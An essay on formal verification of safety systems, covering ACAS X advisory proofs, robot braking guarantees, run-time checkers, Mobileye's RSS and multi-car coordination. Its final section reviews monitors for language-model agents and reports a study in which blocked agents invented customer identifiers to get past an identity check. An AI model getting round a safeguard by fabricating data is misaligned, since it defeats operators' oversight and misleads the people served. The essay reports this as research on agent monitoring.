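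The safe region is much smaller if the pilot takes time to respond. Jeannin and colleagues allow for a pilot who accelerates at up to g/3 in the wrong direction during the delay. With a 3-second delay, the aircraft in this example may need 17 seconds to get clear instead of 5.6. If the pilot flew level for 3 seconds and then climbed, 8.6 seconds would be enough. Some advice outside the safe region would therefore work in practice.

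"Clear of conflict", which means no action is needed, requires a different test because it lets the pilot climb or descend freely. It counts as safe if ACAS X could still give safe advice one second later.

The researchers wrote a program in which ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or chooses another whose safe region contains the intruder. The pilot complies using any permitted acceleration, both aircraft move, and the process repeats. The researchers used KeYmaera to prove that if the intruder starts in the safe region of the first advisory, no near mid-air collision ever occurs, whatever sequence of advisories ACAS X chooses in this way.

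The proof assumes that ACAS X has exact position and velocity data, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the equipped aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed. It does not cover an intruder that also responds to collision-avoidance advice.

The researchers then compared the safe regions with the table, which contains 648,591,384,375 grid points representing combinations of distances, speeds, directions and previous advisories. With the safe regions, they could check the advice at each point by simple arithmetic instead of simulating what would happen next. They called a point a counterexample if the table's advice was not provably safe but some other advisory was.

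| Pilot's delay | Safe, or no safe alternative | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |
| 3 seconds | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |

The 97.7% should not be read as a success rate, because it includes points where no available advisory is provably safe.

### How "do not climb" can create a conflict

In one counterexample, two aircraft approach each other head-on from 4,000 feet apart, closing at 180 feet per second. The equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, while the intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot immediately slows the climb at g/4, the aircraft levels off after about 6 seconds, having gained 155 feet. Altitudes in the table are in feet above the equipped aircraft's starting altitude.

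| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's altitude | Equipped aircraft, no advice | Equipped aircraft, "do not climb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | 600 | 600 | 155 |
| 19.4 s | 500 ft | 228 | 972 | 155 |
| 22.2 s | 0 ft | 89 | 1,111 | 155 |

Without the advice, the aircraft are at the same altitude after 12 seconds, but 1,840 feet apart horizontally. By the time they pass, they are more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. With the advice, they come within 500 feet horizontally when they are about 70 feet apart vertically. The advice therefore induces a near collision that continuing on course would have avoided, unless ACAS X strengthens or reverses it in the meantime.

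Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was the table's inaccurate estimates of the time until the aircraft would meet horizontally. The counterexample led the developers to begin improving the timing components. A follow-up study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), gives a similar example and adds that the ACAS X team had independently found the behaviour through simulation.

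### Why 2.3% is not a rate of induced collisions

Each counterexample compares the table's advice with the alternatives, not with continuing on course. The baseline is therefore close to the best available action, so in some counterexamples the advice fails to reduce an existing hazard rather than making it worse.

In one example, an intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and ACAS X gives no advice. If the pilot climbs for a second before receiving an instruction to descend, a near collision follows. An immediate instruction to descend could prevent it. The near collision would also occur if the aircraft continued on its course, so it is classed as unresolved rather than induced.

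Other counterexamples are false alarms caused by conservative assumptions. The safe regions assume that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, while ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. The regions also allow for the worst possible response during the delay. In one case that the researchers class as induced, the conflict arises when the pilot climbs faster for 3 seconds before obeying an instruction not to climb, which is possible but hardly typical. The theorem shows only that advice inside its safe region prevents a near collision, so advice outside the region may also be safe.

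The percentage is also a share of grid points, not flights, so a common encounter has the same weight as an extremely rare one. The points are closer together in some of the more dangerous areas, and changing the set of points can change the percentage considerably. In one part of the 2016 study, the researchers checked about 196 billion points and found roughly 15 billion counterexamples, or nearly 8%.

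The 2.3% figure is not an upper limit on induced cases either, because the 97.7% includes any point where the table's advice creates a conflict and no other advisory is provably safe. The comparison also omits situations between grid points, where ACAS X combines values from the surrounding points and can choose an advisory that is not the best choice at any of them. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

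To measure worsening, engineers would need to pick out the points where staying on course is safe but following the advice is not. Neither study reports how many such points there are, whereas the TCAS simulations counted induced cases separately.

### Advice that can be corrected later

ACAS X developers told the researchers that judging each advisory as if it were permanent was too restrictive. The 2016 study therefore introduced "safeable" advisories, which are either already safe or can be made safe by a later advisory.

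To test whether an advisory is safeable, the researchers calculate the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could follow before a second advisory takes effect. A first advisory to climb is safeable if the strongest climb would then avoid the intruder even from the lowest path, or if the strongest descent would avoid it even from the highest. They proved in KeYmaera X that no near collision occurs if every advisory is safeable, under similar assumptions about straight flight and perfect information.

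This removed most of the false alarms. In one setting, the pilot follows the first advisory after 3 seconds and the second after 5, with accelerations of up to g/3 during the delay. The number of counterexamples in that setting fell from 14.95 billion to 278 million, even though the safeable test covered more points. Across all 16 settings, the safeable test found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples.

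The remaining cases are more worrying because later advice may be unable to correct them. In one, two descending aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. ACAS X tells the pilot to maintain a descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The fastest descent it can request later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough to escape, and by then it is too late to climb away. An initial instruction to climb would have worked. The researchers gave the developers test encounters based on such cases.

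### Manoeuvring intruders and neural networks

Assuming that the intruder flies straight is a serious limitation, because its pilot may also react. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently. It proves that the pilot of the equipped aircraft can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within stated limits.

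In one version, the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c. If the original proof required an acceleration of a, the equipped aircraft must now be capable of at least a + c. For example, if a is g/4 and c is g/8, it needs 3g/8. This lets its pilot cancel out the intruder's manoeuvre and still gain separation at the original rate. Other versions let the intruder change how fast the aircraft approach each other horizontally.

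These results cover more realistic intruders but give a weaker guarantee about the pilot's responses. In the earlier proofs, every permitted response to a safe advisory avoids a near collision, whereas in the game the pilot is guaranteed only to have at least one response that does. A pilot who accelerates at only g/4 against a manoeuvring intruder is not guaranteed to avoid a near collision.

Another line of research replaces the table with a neural network, which takes up less memory. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) trained nine networks to imitate VerticalCAS, a simplified policy loosely based on an early ACAS X prototype. They then used the tool Reluplex to search for advice that was not safeable in situations where safeable advice existed. Reluplex covers every input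 in a chosen region, including those between grid points, so if it finds no counterexample, none exists there.

The researchers divided the search into 42,032 regions and found counterexamples in 3,957, or 9.4%. About two-thirds involved "clear of conflict". As with the table, this is not a failure rate in flight, because a single bad input is enough for a whole region to count. Many counterexamples lay on the boundary between two advisories, where the network had to switch at one exact point, a requirement Julian and colleagues considered too strict. Their test did not include pilot delay, and VerticalCAS is not the system that aircraft carry, so the results don't measure the safety of ACAS X.

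As of October 2025, regulators still required TCAS on large passenger aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X had been accepted as an international standard, and TCAS would remain in use well after ACAS X was introduced. ACAS Xa is the version meant to replace TCAS, while Xu, sXu and Xr also give horizontal advice and are designed for unmanned aircraft. The comparison of 648 billion points used run 13, a development version of ACAS Xa from about 2015, so the percentages from that comparison don't describe later versions. Engineers can reuse the safe regions, but they have to repeat the comparison for each new table.

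### Robots that leave others room to stop

A ground robot cannot avoid every collision, because somebody could run into it while it is standing still. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove different kinds of safety, depending on what the robot can control.

Passive safety requires the robot to be stationary if a collision occurs. In symbols, with v for the robot's speed and d for its distance from the obstacle,

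v ≠ 0 → d > 0.

The robot needs enough room to brake, including an allowance for its reaction time. If obstacles are stationary, it may accelerate only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

Here A is the robot's maximum acceleration, b its minimum braking power and ε the longest time before it can make a new decision. The first term is the distance it needs to stop from its current speed. The second is the distance it may cover before its next decision, plus the extra braking distance due to any speed it gains in that time. At 1 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s² and ε equal to 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.71 metres.

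If an obstacle may also approach at 2 m/s, it could cover 2.4 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot may take to stop, so the robot needs about 3.1 metres in total. The proof of passive safety assumes that obstacles have a known maximum speed but can move in any direction.

A passively safe robot can still stop right in front of a forklift. Passive friendly safety rules this out by also requiring the stationary robot to leave a distance of more than

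V²/(2b₀) + τV,

where V is the obstacle's maximum speed, b₀ its minimum braking power and τ its maximum reaction time. If a forklift travels at 3 m/s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has a driver who reacts within a second, it needs 3 + 3 = 6 metres. A robot that stops 4 metres ahead of it is passively safe but not passively friendly.

The proof must show that every possible run of the robot leaves enough space, and that the obstacle then has at least one run in which it stops without a collision. If the obstacle's driver has room to brake but does not, the robot has still met the requirement.

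Passive friendly safety captures an important part of not making a hazard worse, because it requires the robot to leave others able to avoid hitting it. But it covers only collisions with the robot. In the doorway example, a worker walking towards the exit can easily stop before reaching the robot, so holding satisfies the requirement even though the robot blocks her escape from the gas.

The requirement also has no baseline. If a forklift is already too close to a stationary robot when the robot chooses its action, the robot violates the distance condition whether it stays where it is or moves slightly further into the forklift's path. To compare these actions, engineers would need to measure the size of the violation.

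### When the system starts outside the safe region

If p is false at the start, p → [α]q is vacuously true. The theorem about safe advisories therefore does not determine which advisory to choose when none is safe.

In the 2016 study, between 1.7% and 2.2% of grid points in the ACAS X table had no available advisory that passed the safeable test, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. Some of these points may be less dangerous than they appear, because the test is conservative, but at others a near collision is unavoidable.

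A table that minimises cost may give no advice in these encounters. Katz and colleagues show this in a simplified example where neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision, so giving no advice has the lowest cost. Julian and colleagues found the same tendency in VerticalCAS. They changed the policy so that in the last 6 seconds it gives the advice it would have given with 6 seconds remaining.

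Giving no advisory is no worse than continuing on course, but it may miss a chance to help. Increasing vertical separation from 10 feet to 90 feet would make the aircraft much less likely to touch, although the encounter would still count as a near mid-air collision.

The robot example shows how a proof can cover a start from which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the robot is only 1 metre from the wall, again travelling at 2 m/s with maximum braking of 1 m/s². Then M = 2bd − v² is −2, so the robot cannot stop in time. M still stays constant under full braking, because the calculation that showed this did not assume M was positive. When the robot reaches the wall, d is zero, so v² = 2 and it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s. With weaker braking, M would fall and the robot would hit the wall faster.

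Engineers can therefore record the starting value of M as m and prove

M = m → [α](M ≥ m).

This means that the program never makes the situation worse, as measured by M, however bad it is at the start. This property is the continuous version of the model-checking formula that compares the gas level with a stored value. It assumes that the robot can apply full braking immediately and that M is a suitable measure of danger.

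### Getting back into the safe region

A system can avoid worsening a violation without ever ending it. To prove that a system returns to its safe region, engineers can show that the violation decreases by at least a fixed amount in each unit of time. For example, if gas is 6 units above its limit and a fan reduces it by at least 1 unit per minute, it reaches the limit within 6 minutes. A system can sometimes also return by changing its action. For example, an aircraft may be outside the safe region for one advisory but inside the region for another.

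Control engineers often use a barrier function, which is positive or zero inside the safe region and negative outside it. If M is such a function, a common condition is

M′ ≥ −kM,

where k is a positive constant. Inside the region, M may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Outside the region, −kM is positive, so M has to rise. The larger the violation, the faster it must shrink.

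To see why, multiply M by e^(kt). The rate of change of the result is e^(kt)(M′ + kM), which the condition makes positive or zero. It follows that

M(t) ≥ M(0)e^(−kt).

If M starts at −6, the violation after t is therefore at most 6e^(−kt).

Suppose the gas concentration x has a limit of 10, so M = 10 − x, and is now 16. A leak adds 2 units per minute, and a robot controls a fan that removes u units per minute. Then M′ = u − 2, and the barrier condition becomes

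u ≥ 2 + k(x − 10).

With k = 0.5 per minute, the fan must initially remove at least 5 units per minute. If it always runs at the minimum required rate, the excess falls from 6 to 3.6 after one minute and 0.8 after four, approaching zero but never reaching it. The engineers can guarantee that the gas falls below 10 within 3.9 minutes by using a stricter limit of 9 in the barrier function.

The barrier condition is stronger than non-worsening because it requires improvement from any start outside the region, so it suits hazards that the system can control. If the fan can remove only 1.5 units of gas per minute, the gas rises whatever the robot does, and no choice satisfies the condition. Running the fan still helps, because the gas rises by 0.5 units per minute instead of 2. Engineers can see this only by comparing the result with a run in which the fan is off.

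The proof also assumes that the robot measures the gas correctly, can adjust the fan continuously and has the correct leak rate. If the leak adds 4 units per minute but the robot calculates the fan speed for 2, the gas level settles at 14 instead of returning to 10. A level that starts at 16 still falls, but one that starts at 11 rises to 14, even though the violation should shrink according to the proof.

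## Checking decisions at run time

A proof that a fan can clear a leak of 2 units per minute gives no protection when the leak adds 4 units per minute. Engineers often can't know the real leak rate when they write the proof, but the robot can compare its measurements with the model while it works and use a component called a run-time checker to test each action before taking it.

An autonomous system needs a checker because its model may be wrong and because the hazard may be new. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) point out that certification often assumes that engineers can identify a finite set of hazards beforehand and that this set stays the same over the system's life. These assumptions may not hold for a complex autonomous system.

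The planner may also be a learned model that is too large to verify, such as a neural network that turns camera images directly into a path for a car. Road testing is not a practical substitute for verification. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calculates that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require repeating the test. Even then, a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a death.

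### The checker as an algorithm

Suppose a neural network controls the robot in the doorway and proposes driving past the pipe. The baseline is holding, and the gas sensor reads 2 but may be wrong by one grade. The checker works in four steps:

1. **Estimate the hazards.** It lists every state that fits the sensor readings. Here these are (1,1), (2,1) and (3,1).
2. **Predict both actions.** For each of these states, and for each combination of outside events such as a growing leak, it works out the result of the proposed action and the result of the baseline.
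3. **Compare them.** The proposed action passes if it is no worse than the baseline in every case. Driving past fails because a spark would raise the gas to 3, while holding could leave it at 1 or 2.
4. **Permit or replace.** The checker permits an action that passes. Otherwise it tries alternatives in a fixed order, ending with the baseline. Backing out passes in every case, so the robot backs out.

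The advantage of this arrangement is that the planner can be as large and unreliable as its developers like, because the checker replaces its bad proposals. Engineers only have to verify the checker, which is much smaller. They need to prove that:

- the list of possible states always includes the real one;
- the predictions always include what really happens;
- the program compares the two actions correctly;
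- the checker finishes in time, with a replacement ready if it doesn't;
- no action can reach the motors without passing through the checker;
- after every action that the checker permits, the baseline is still available for the next decision.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If the baseline is to back out, the checker has to block any action that would leave the robot somewhere it can't back out of, even if that action adds no immediate danger.

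Timing matters because the world changes during the check. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for groups of automated cars that takes about 80 milliseconds on average when it intervenes. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.2 metres in that time, so the predictions have to start from where the car will be when the check ends.

### ModelPlex

The first two proofs on the list depend on a model of the surroundings. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, tests whether the real system is still behaving like the model. It starts from a model that engineers have already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. If x stands for the last measurements and x⁺ for the new ones, the test is whether the model α has at least one run that leads from x to x⁺:

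⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

Before the system goes into operation, a theorem prover turns this formula into a condition in ordinary arithmetic that the system can evaluate quickly. If the condition holds, the proof covers what has just happened. If it fails, the system switches to a fallback action. Engineers can use the same method to test an unverified planner's decision against the verified controller before the system acts on it.

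Suppose the robot braking towards a wall is d = 3 metres from it, travelling at v = 2 m/s, and the model assumes braking of at least b = 1 m/s². The quantity M = 2bd − v² starts at 2 and does not fall in any run of the model. The table shows what the robot measures half a second later.

| Floor | Speed | Distance | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, braking at 1 m/s² | 1.5 m/s | 2.125 m | 2 |
| Oily, braking at 0.5 m/s² | 1.75 m/s | 2.063 m | 1.06 |

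On the oily floor M has fallen, so the model no longer describes the robot. Even with the brakes fully on, the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s. Detecting that the model is wrong does not restore the guarantee, so the fallback needs its own proof under weaker assumptions. Here that would mean starting to brake at least 4 metres from the wall in case the floor is oily. Real measurements also contain errors, so the model has to allow some tolerance or the test will fail constantly.

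*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies monitors derived from a formal model to automated driving. The paper uses KeYmaera X to prove that cars following a set of driving rules do not collide along the direction of travel. It then compiles the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses the monitors to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation. Counterexamples from the simulation carry over to the formal model, so engineers can use them to correct it.

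A monitor of this kind tests only the quantities in the model. If the model has no variable for a person under the car, the car's speed and position could match the model perfectly while someone is trapped there, as in the Cruise accident.

### Systems that certify themselves

Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that an autonomous system monitor whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. To do this, the system would contain a safety model and a self model. The safety model lists the assumptions and precautions from the original safety case, the documented argument for certifying the system. The self model describes each component and how it should behave.

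For example, the self model might specify that a sensor sends 20 readings per second. If the rate drops to 10, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty, and then rely on other sensors, change its task or tell an operator. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate is harder to detect, and the system then needs a description of plausible data.

The system would detect that it was leaving its certified limits, or about to, and take remedial action so that the problems "do not get any worse", rather than certify itself again under the new conditions. This is very close to non-worsening, but the phrase does not specify how to measure the problems or what to compare them with. Fisher and colleagues do require the safety model to cover the effects of inaction as well as action, and a checker needs that information if its baseline is doing nothing.

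If the robot's gas sensor failed while it was in the doorway, the robot would be outside its certified limits. Its remedial action might be to stop and call an operator, which would leave the worker's exit blocked. The checker therefore has to check remedial actions as it does any other action.

### When no option passes

The baseline action always passes a comparison with itself, so at least one action passes as long as the system can still take the baseline. Every action can fail the check if the baseline becomes unavailable, if the checker compares actions with the starting state while a hazard is growing, or if the system can't identify which of several hazards it faces.

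Suppose the site's rule makes backing out the baseline, with a 0.06 probability of injury, but a fallen shelf blocks the way behind the robot. The remaining actions are closing the valve (0.086), holding (0.10) and driving past (0.16), which all fail the check because they are riskier than the baseline. Switching to an easier baseline would only hide the failure, so the robot needs a rule for choosing among actions that fail the check.

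Stopping is the simplest rule and makes the robot predictable to the people around it. But here, stopping keeps the exit blocked and is riskier than closing the valve.

Another rule is to choose the action that worsens the hazard least. Closing the valve exceeds the baseline by 0.026 and holding exceeds it by 0.04, so the robot closes the valve. But this choice depends on probabilities the robot may not know, since holding is better if more than about 13% of valves are corroded.

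Choosing an action by a fixed ranking of hazards requires no probabilities. If gas ranks above the exit, the robot holds, because both of the other actions could start a fire. But it would hold no matter how unlikely a fire was.

Handing over to a human can work well if the human has information the robot lacks, such as that a technician replaced the valve last week. However, the robot still needs one of the other rules to determine what it does while it waits. The human may also respond too late. Fisher and colleagues expect that highly autonomous systems will often have no operator able to make decisions quickly.

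When no action passes the check, the most defensible response is probably to choose the action that worsens hazards least, using cautious estimates that engineers set beforehand, and to call a human at the same time. A priority order is a reasonable substitute when nobody can estimate the probabilities. In either case, the checker should record that no action passed, so that nobody later counts the decision as a success.

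### Mobileye's rule on causing another accident

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, accept, as Mitsch and colleagues do for ground robots, that no vehicle can prevent every collision. They aim to guarantee that the automated car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

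Part of the model is a safe following distance. If the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at w, the distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the hardest the front car can brake. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 26 metres. If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the hazard exists before the rear car has done anything wrong. The rear car must then respond by braking at b or more, after its response time, until the distance is safe again.

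The fifth rule of RSS covers hazards that appear too suddenly for this. If a car can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object appearing in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane, even if this breaks a traffic rule, provided that it would not cause a different collision. In TCAS terms, the car must resolve collisions where it can and must not induce new ones.

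The rule also forbids the car to replace a serious accident with a minor one. A car about to hit a lorry at high speed is not allowed to scrape an empty parked car instead. Shashua (2017) defends this in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* on the grounds that judgements of severity are subjective and may miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car. That is a good argument when both collisions involve occupied cars at similar speeds. It is much weaker for the empty parked car, where refusing to compare severity may lead to a death that could have been avoided by accepting minor damage.

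Shashua says society could allow such exchanges under a principle he calls "blame transitivity", which assigns responsibility for the whole chain of events to whoever started it. This would settle who is liable, but the car would still need a way to determine which collision is less severe.

Shashua, who was Mobileye's chief executive, also reports that RSS assigns blame sensibly in all 37 types of crash in a US study, which together cover 99.4% of about 6 million crashes. He had not yet published the analysis. Even if it is right, assigning blame sensibly is not evidence of how many crashes the rules would prevent. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) independently restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, partly to expose ambiguities that are easy to miss in ordinary language. It treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

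### Emergency manoeuvres

A minimal-risk manoeuvre is an action meant to bring a vehicle into the safest state it can reach when it can't continue normally, often by stopping in its lane or pulling over. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) study a more aggressive version that includes sharp steering and controlled skidding.

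They first list the hazards and possible losses, then use STPA to find ways the manoeuvre itself could be unsafe. For example, an unnecessary swerve could cause a rear-end collision, and a late one could take the car into oncoming traffic. Finally, they model the stages from detecting a hazard to recovery or an accident, and use the model to generate test scenarios.

The evaluation used 1,880 simulations of a truck blocking a T-junction, with different car speeds, times to collision and levels of road grip. The main comparison covers 1,165 cases on a road with good grip, at speeds of 30 to 72 km/h.

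| Result | Braking only | Steering manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% |
| Mean impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.0 to 9.3 km/h |
| Collisions avoided at 72 km/h | none | about 35% |

Only 22 of the 1,165 cases involved a collision that the car could not avoid but could make less severe. Usually, the car either avoided the collision completely or could not reduce its severity with any manoeuvre. With one second of warning and a friction coefficient below 0.3, typical of ice, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed tested.

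The results are good evidence that braking alone is not always the safest response, but the size of the difference is less certain. Arab and colleagues report that braking avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h. Their stopping formula implies that 0.85 seconds of warning is enough at 60 km/h on a dry road, so the simulations may understate what braking can do. The parameters they varied also don't include other traffic, and a swerve that avoids the truck might hit somebody else, so the 81% doesn't show how often a swerve would satisfy Mobileye's rule.

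Swerving is not always better either. In eight further tests that varied the width of the gap beside the truck, a simple swerve never made the outcome less severe when the gap was narrow, while braking did in half of those cases. Eight tests are too few to establish a rate, but the swerve failed because a car can't fit through a gap narrower than itself.

A checker therefore has to predict the effects of stopping or pulling over, as it would for any other action, rather than assume they are harmless. This includes predicting how hard the vehicles behind would have to brake and whether the road's edge is clear. Either action may still be the best one available.

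### When each system passes but the group fails

A checker on one vehicle can also miss hazards that arise when several vehicles act at once. Suppose two robots are in a room with two exits, and each plans to pause in a different doorway. Each robot's checker treats the other robot as stationary and approves the move, because a worker inside could still leave through the other exit. Both robots then move, blocking both exits and trapping the worker.

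Each action is no worse than its own baseline, but the two together are worse than a baseline in which both robots wait. If each checker instead allowed for anything the other robot might do, neither robot could ever enter a doorway. The robots can avoid both problems by reserving doorways one at a time, which requires them to communicate.

Rules about blame leave the same gap. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) defines responsibility so that a car following the agreed policy is never responsible for an accident, but it leaves as an open problem whether every accident has a responsible party. Without a proof that every accident does, a crash could still happen even if every car followed the policy.

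Wang and colleagues studied the problem in simulated traffic on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars on overlapping paths, along with other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They tested seven driving systems and ran every experiment five times. For three of the systems, all neural networks, they compared driving without a checker to driving with ARGUS or COSAFE. ARGUS checks each car separately and takes over when it predicts danger. COSAFE, which they developed, uses a roadside computer that receives the planned paths of all participating cars and chooses replacement paths jointly.

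| Driving system | Collisions: no checker | ARGUS | COSAFE | Deadlocks: no checker | ARGUS | COSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

A deadlock occurs when cars block one another in a circle, as when two cars each wait for the other to cross a junction. COSAFE detects one by drawing an arrow from each stuck car to the car blocking it and looking for a loop. ARGUS cut collisions by half to four-fifths but increased deadlocks with every system, because each car gave way without information about what the others would do. ARGUS was still much better overall than no checker, unless a deadlock is far more harmful than a collision.

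The clearest evidence of joint worsening comes from a modified version of COSAFE. It kept the shared information and the hazard detection, but let each endangered car choose its own best replacement path. With TCP, this version had 82 collisions, compared with 21 without any checker and 2 when the computer chose the paths jointly. Each path looked good by itself, but the paths conflicted. Giving the cars a fixed order of priority reduced collisions to 18.

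Even COSAFE increased deadlocks with VAD, from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues explain that the cars were sometimes already too close for any forward path to work, and because the system does not include reversing among its options, it stopped them all. This often turned an imminent collision into a deadlock, which is usually better, though the stationary cars may then block an ambulance.

Unnecessary interventions matter too, because they replace a harmless plan with one that other drivers may not expect. The researchers counted an intervention as necessary if the unprotected cars committed a violation within the next three seconds. By this test, about 36% of ARGUS's interventions with TCP were unnecessary, compared with 16% of COSAFE's.

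These results come from simulations by COSAFE's own developers, and the system works only if cars share their plans and follow the roadside computer's instructions. With TCP, delaying the computer's messages by half a second raised collisions from 2 to 6, still far fewer than without a checker.

### Agents driven by language models

Some agents use a language model to decide which software tools to call or which robot actions to take. Their plans are hard to verify in advance because the model writes them as it goes along. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for such agents. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature form of enforcement, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

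AgentSpec, one of the systems they review, is a small language for writing rules that a program applies to each proposed action. A rule names the kind of action that triggers it, a condition to test and a response. For the doorway robot, a rule might apply whenever the language model proposes driving past the pipe, test whether the gas level is at least 2, and block the action if so. Other responses are to record the action or redirect the agent. According to Dantas and colleagues, the tests of AgentSpec found that it:

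- prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code;
- eliminated all hazardous actions by agents that control robots;
- achieved full compliance with the rules in automated driving;
- took milliseconds to evaluate each rule.

These figures measure compliance with existing rules. They don't show whether the rules covered the right hazards or whether obeying them left people safer. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest rating, "Very Low", to the evidence that such enforcement achieves full compliance, because it comes from two studies in narrow domains.

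Blocking an action also doesn't ensure that the agent does something better next. In a study of customer-service tasks with two small open-weight models, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the verifier tax. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, often by inventing customer identifiers to get past an identity check. This finding too comes from one study, and larger models might behave differently. The 5% figure alone doesn't show how much the monitor lowered the success rate, since that requires the same agents' success rate without it.

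Another system, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of just blocking it. In its tests, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that a checker for language-model agents, like one for robots, should have a replacement action ready.

None of these rules compares an action with a baseline. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about the steps of a single plan, so a rule can forbid a state or a sequence of actions but can't refer to what would have happened otherwise. ProbGuard, which they also review, comes closer by estimating the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state, but it compares that probability with a threshold rather than with the risk of another course of action.

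Blocking a forbidden action can prolong an existing hazard. Suppose an agent finds that a server is leaking customers' records, but a rule forbids it to shut down any server in use. The monitor blocks the shutdown and the leak continues, although nobody has checked whether doing nothing is safer. Under a non-worsening rule, the monitor would instead compare the records lost and the service interrupted with and without the shutdown. To do this, it would need a model of what each tool does, and someone would have to decide how much interruption is acceptable to stop the leak.

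Writing such rules is difficult. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which language models translated planning tasks into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. These figures come from older models and one benchmark, but a checker that enforces a mistranslated rule can approve the action the rule was meant to prevent.
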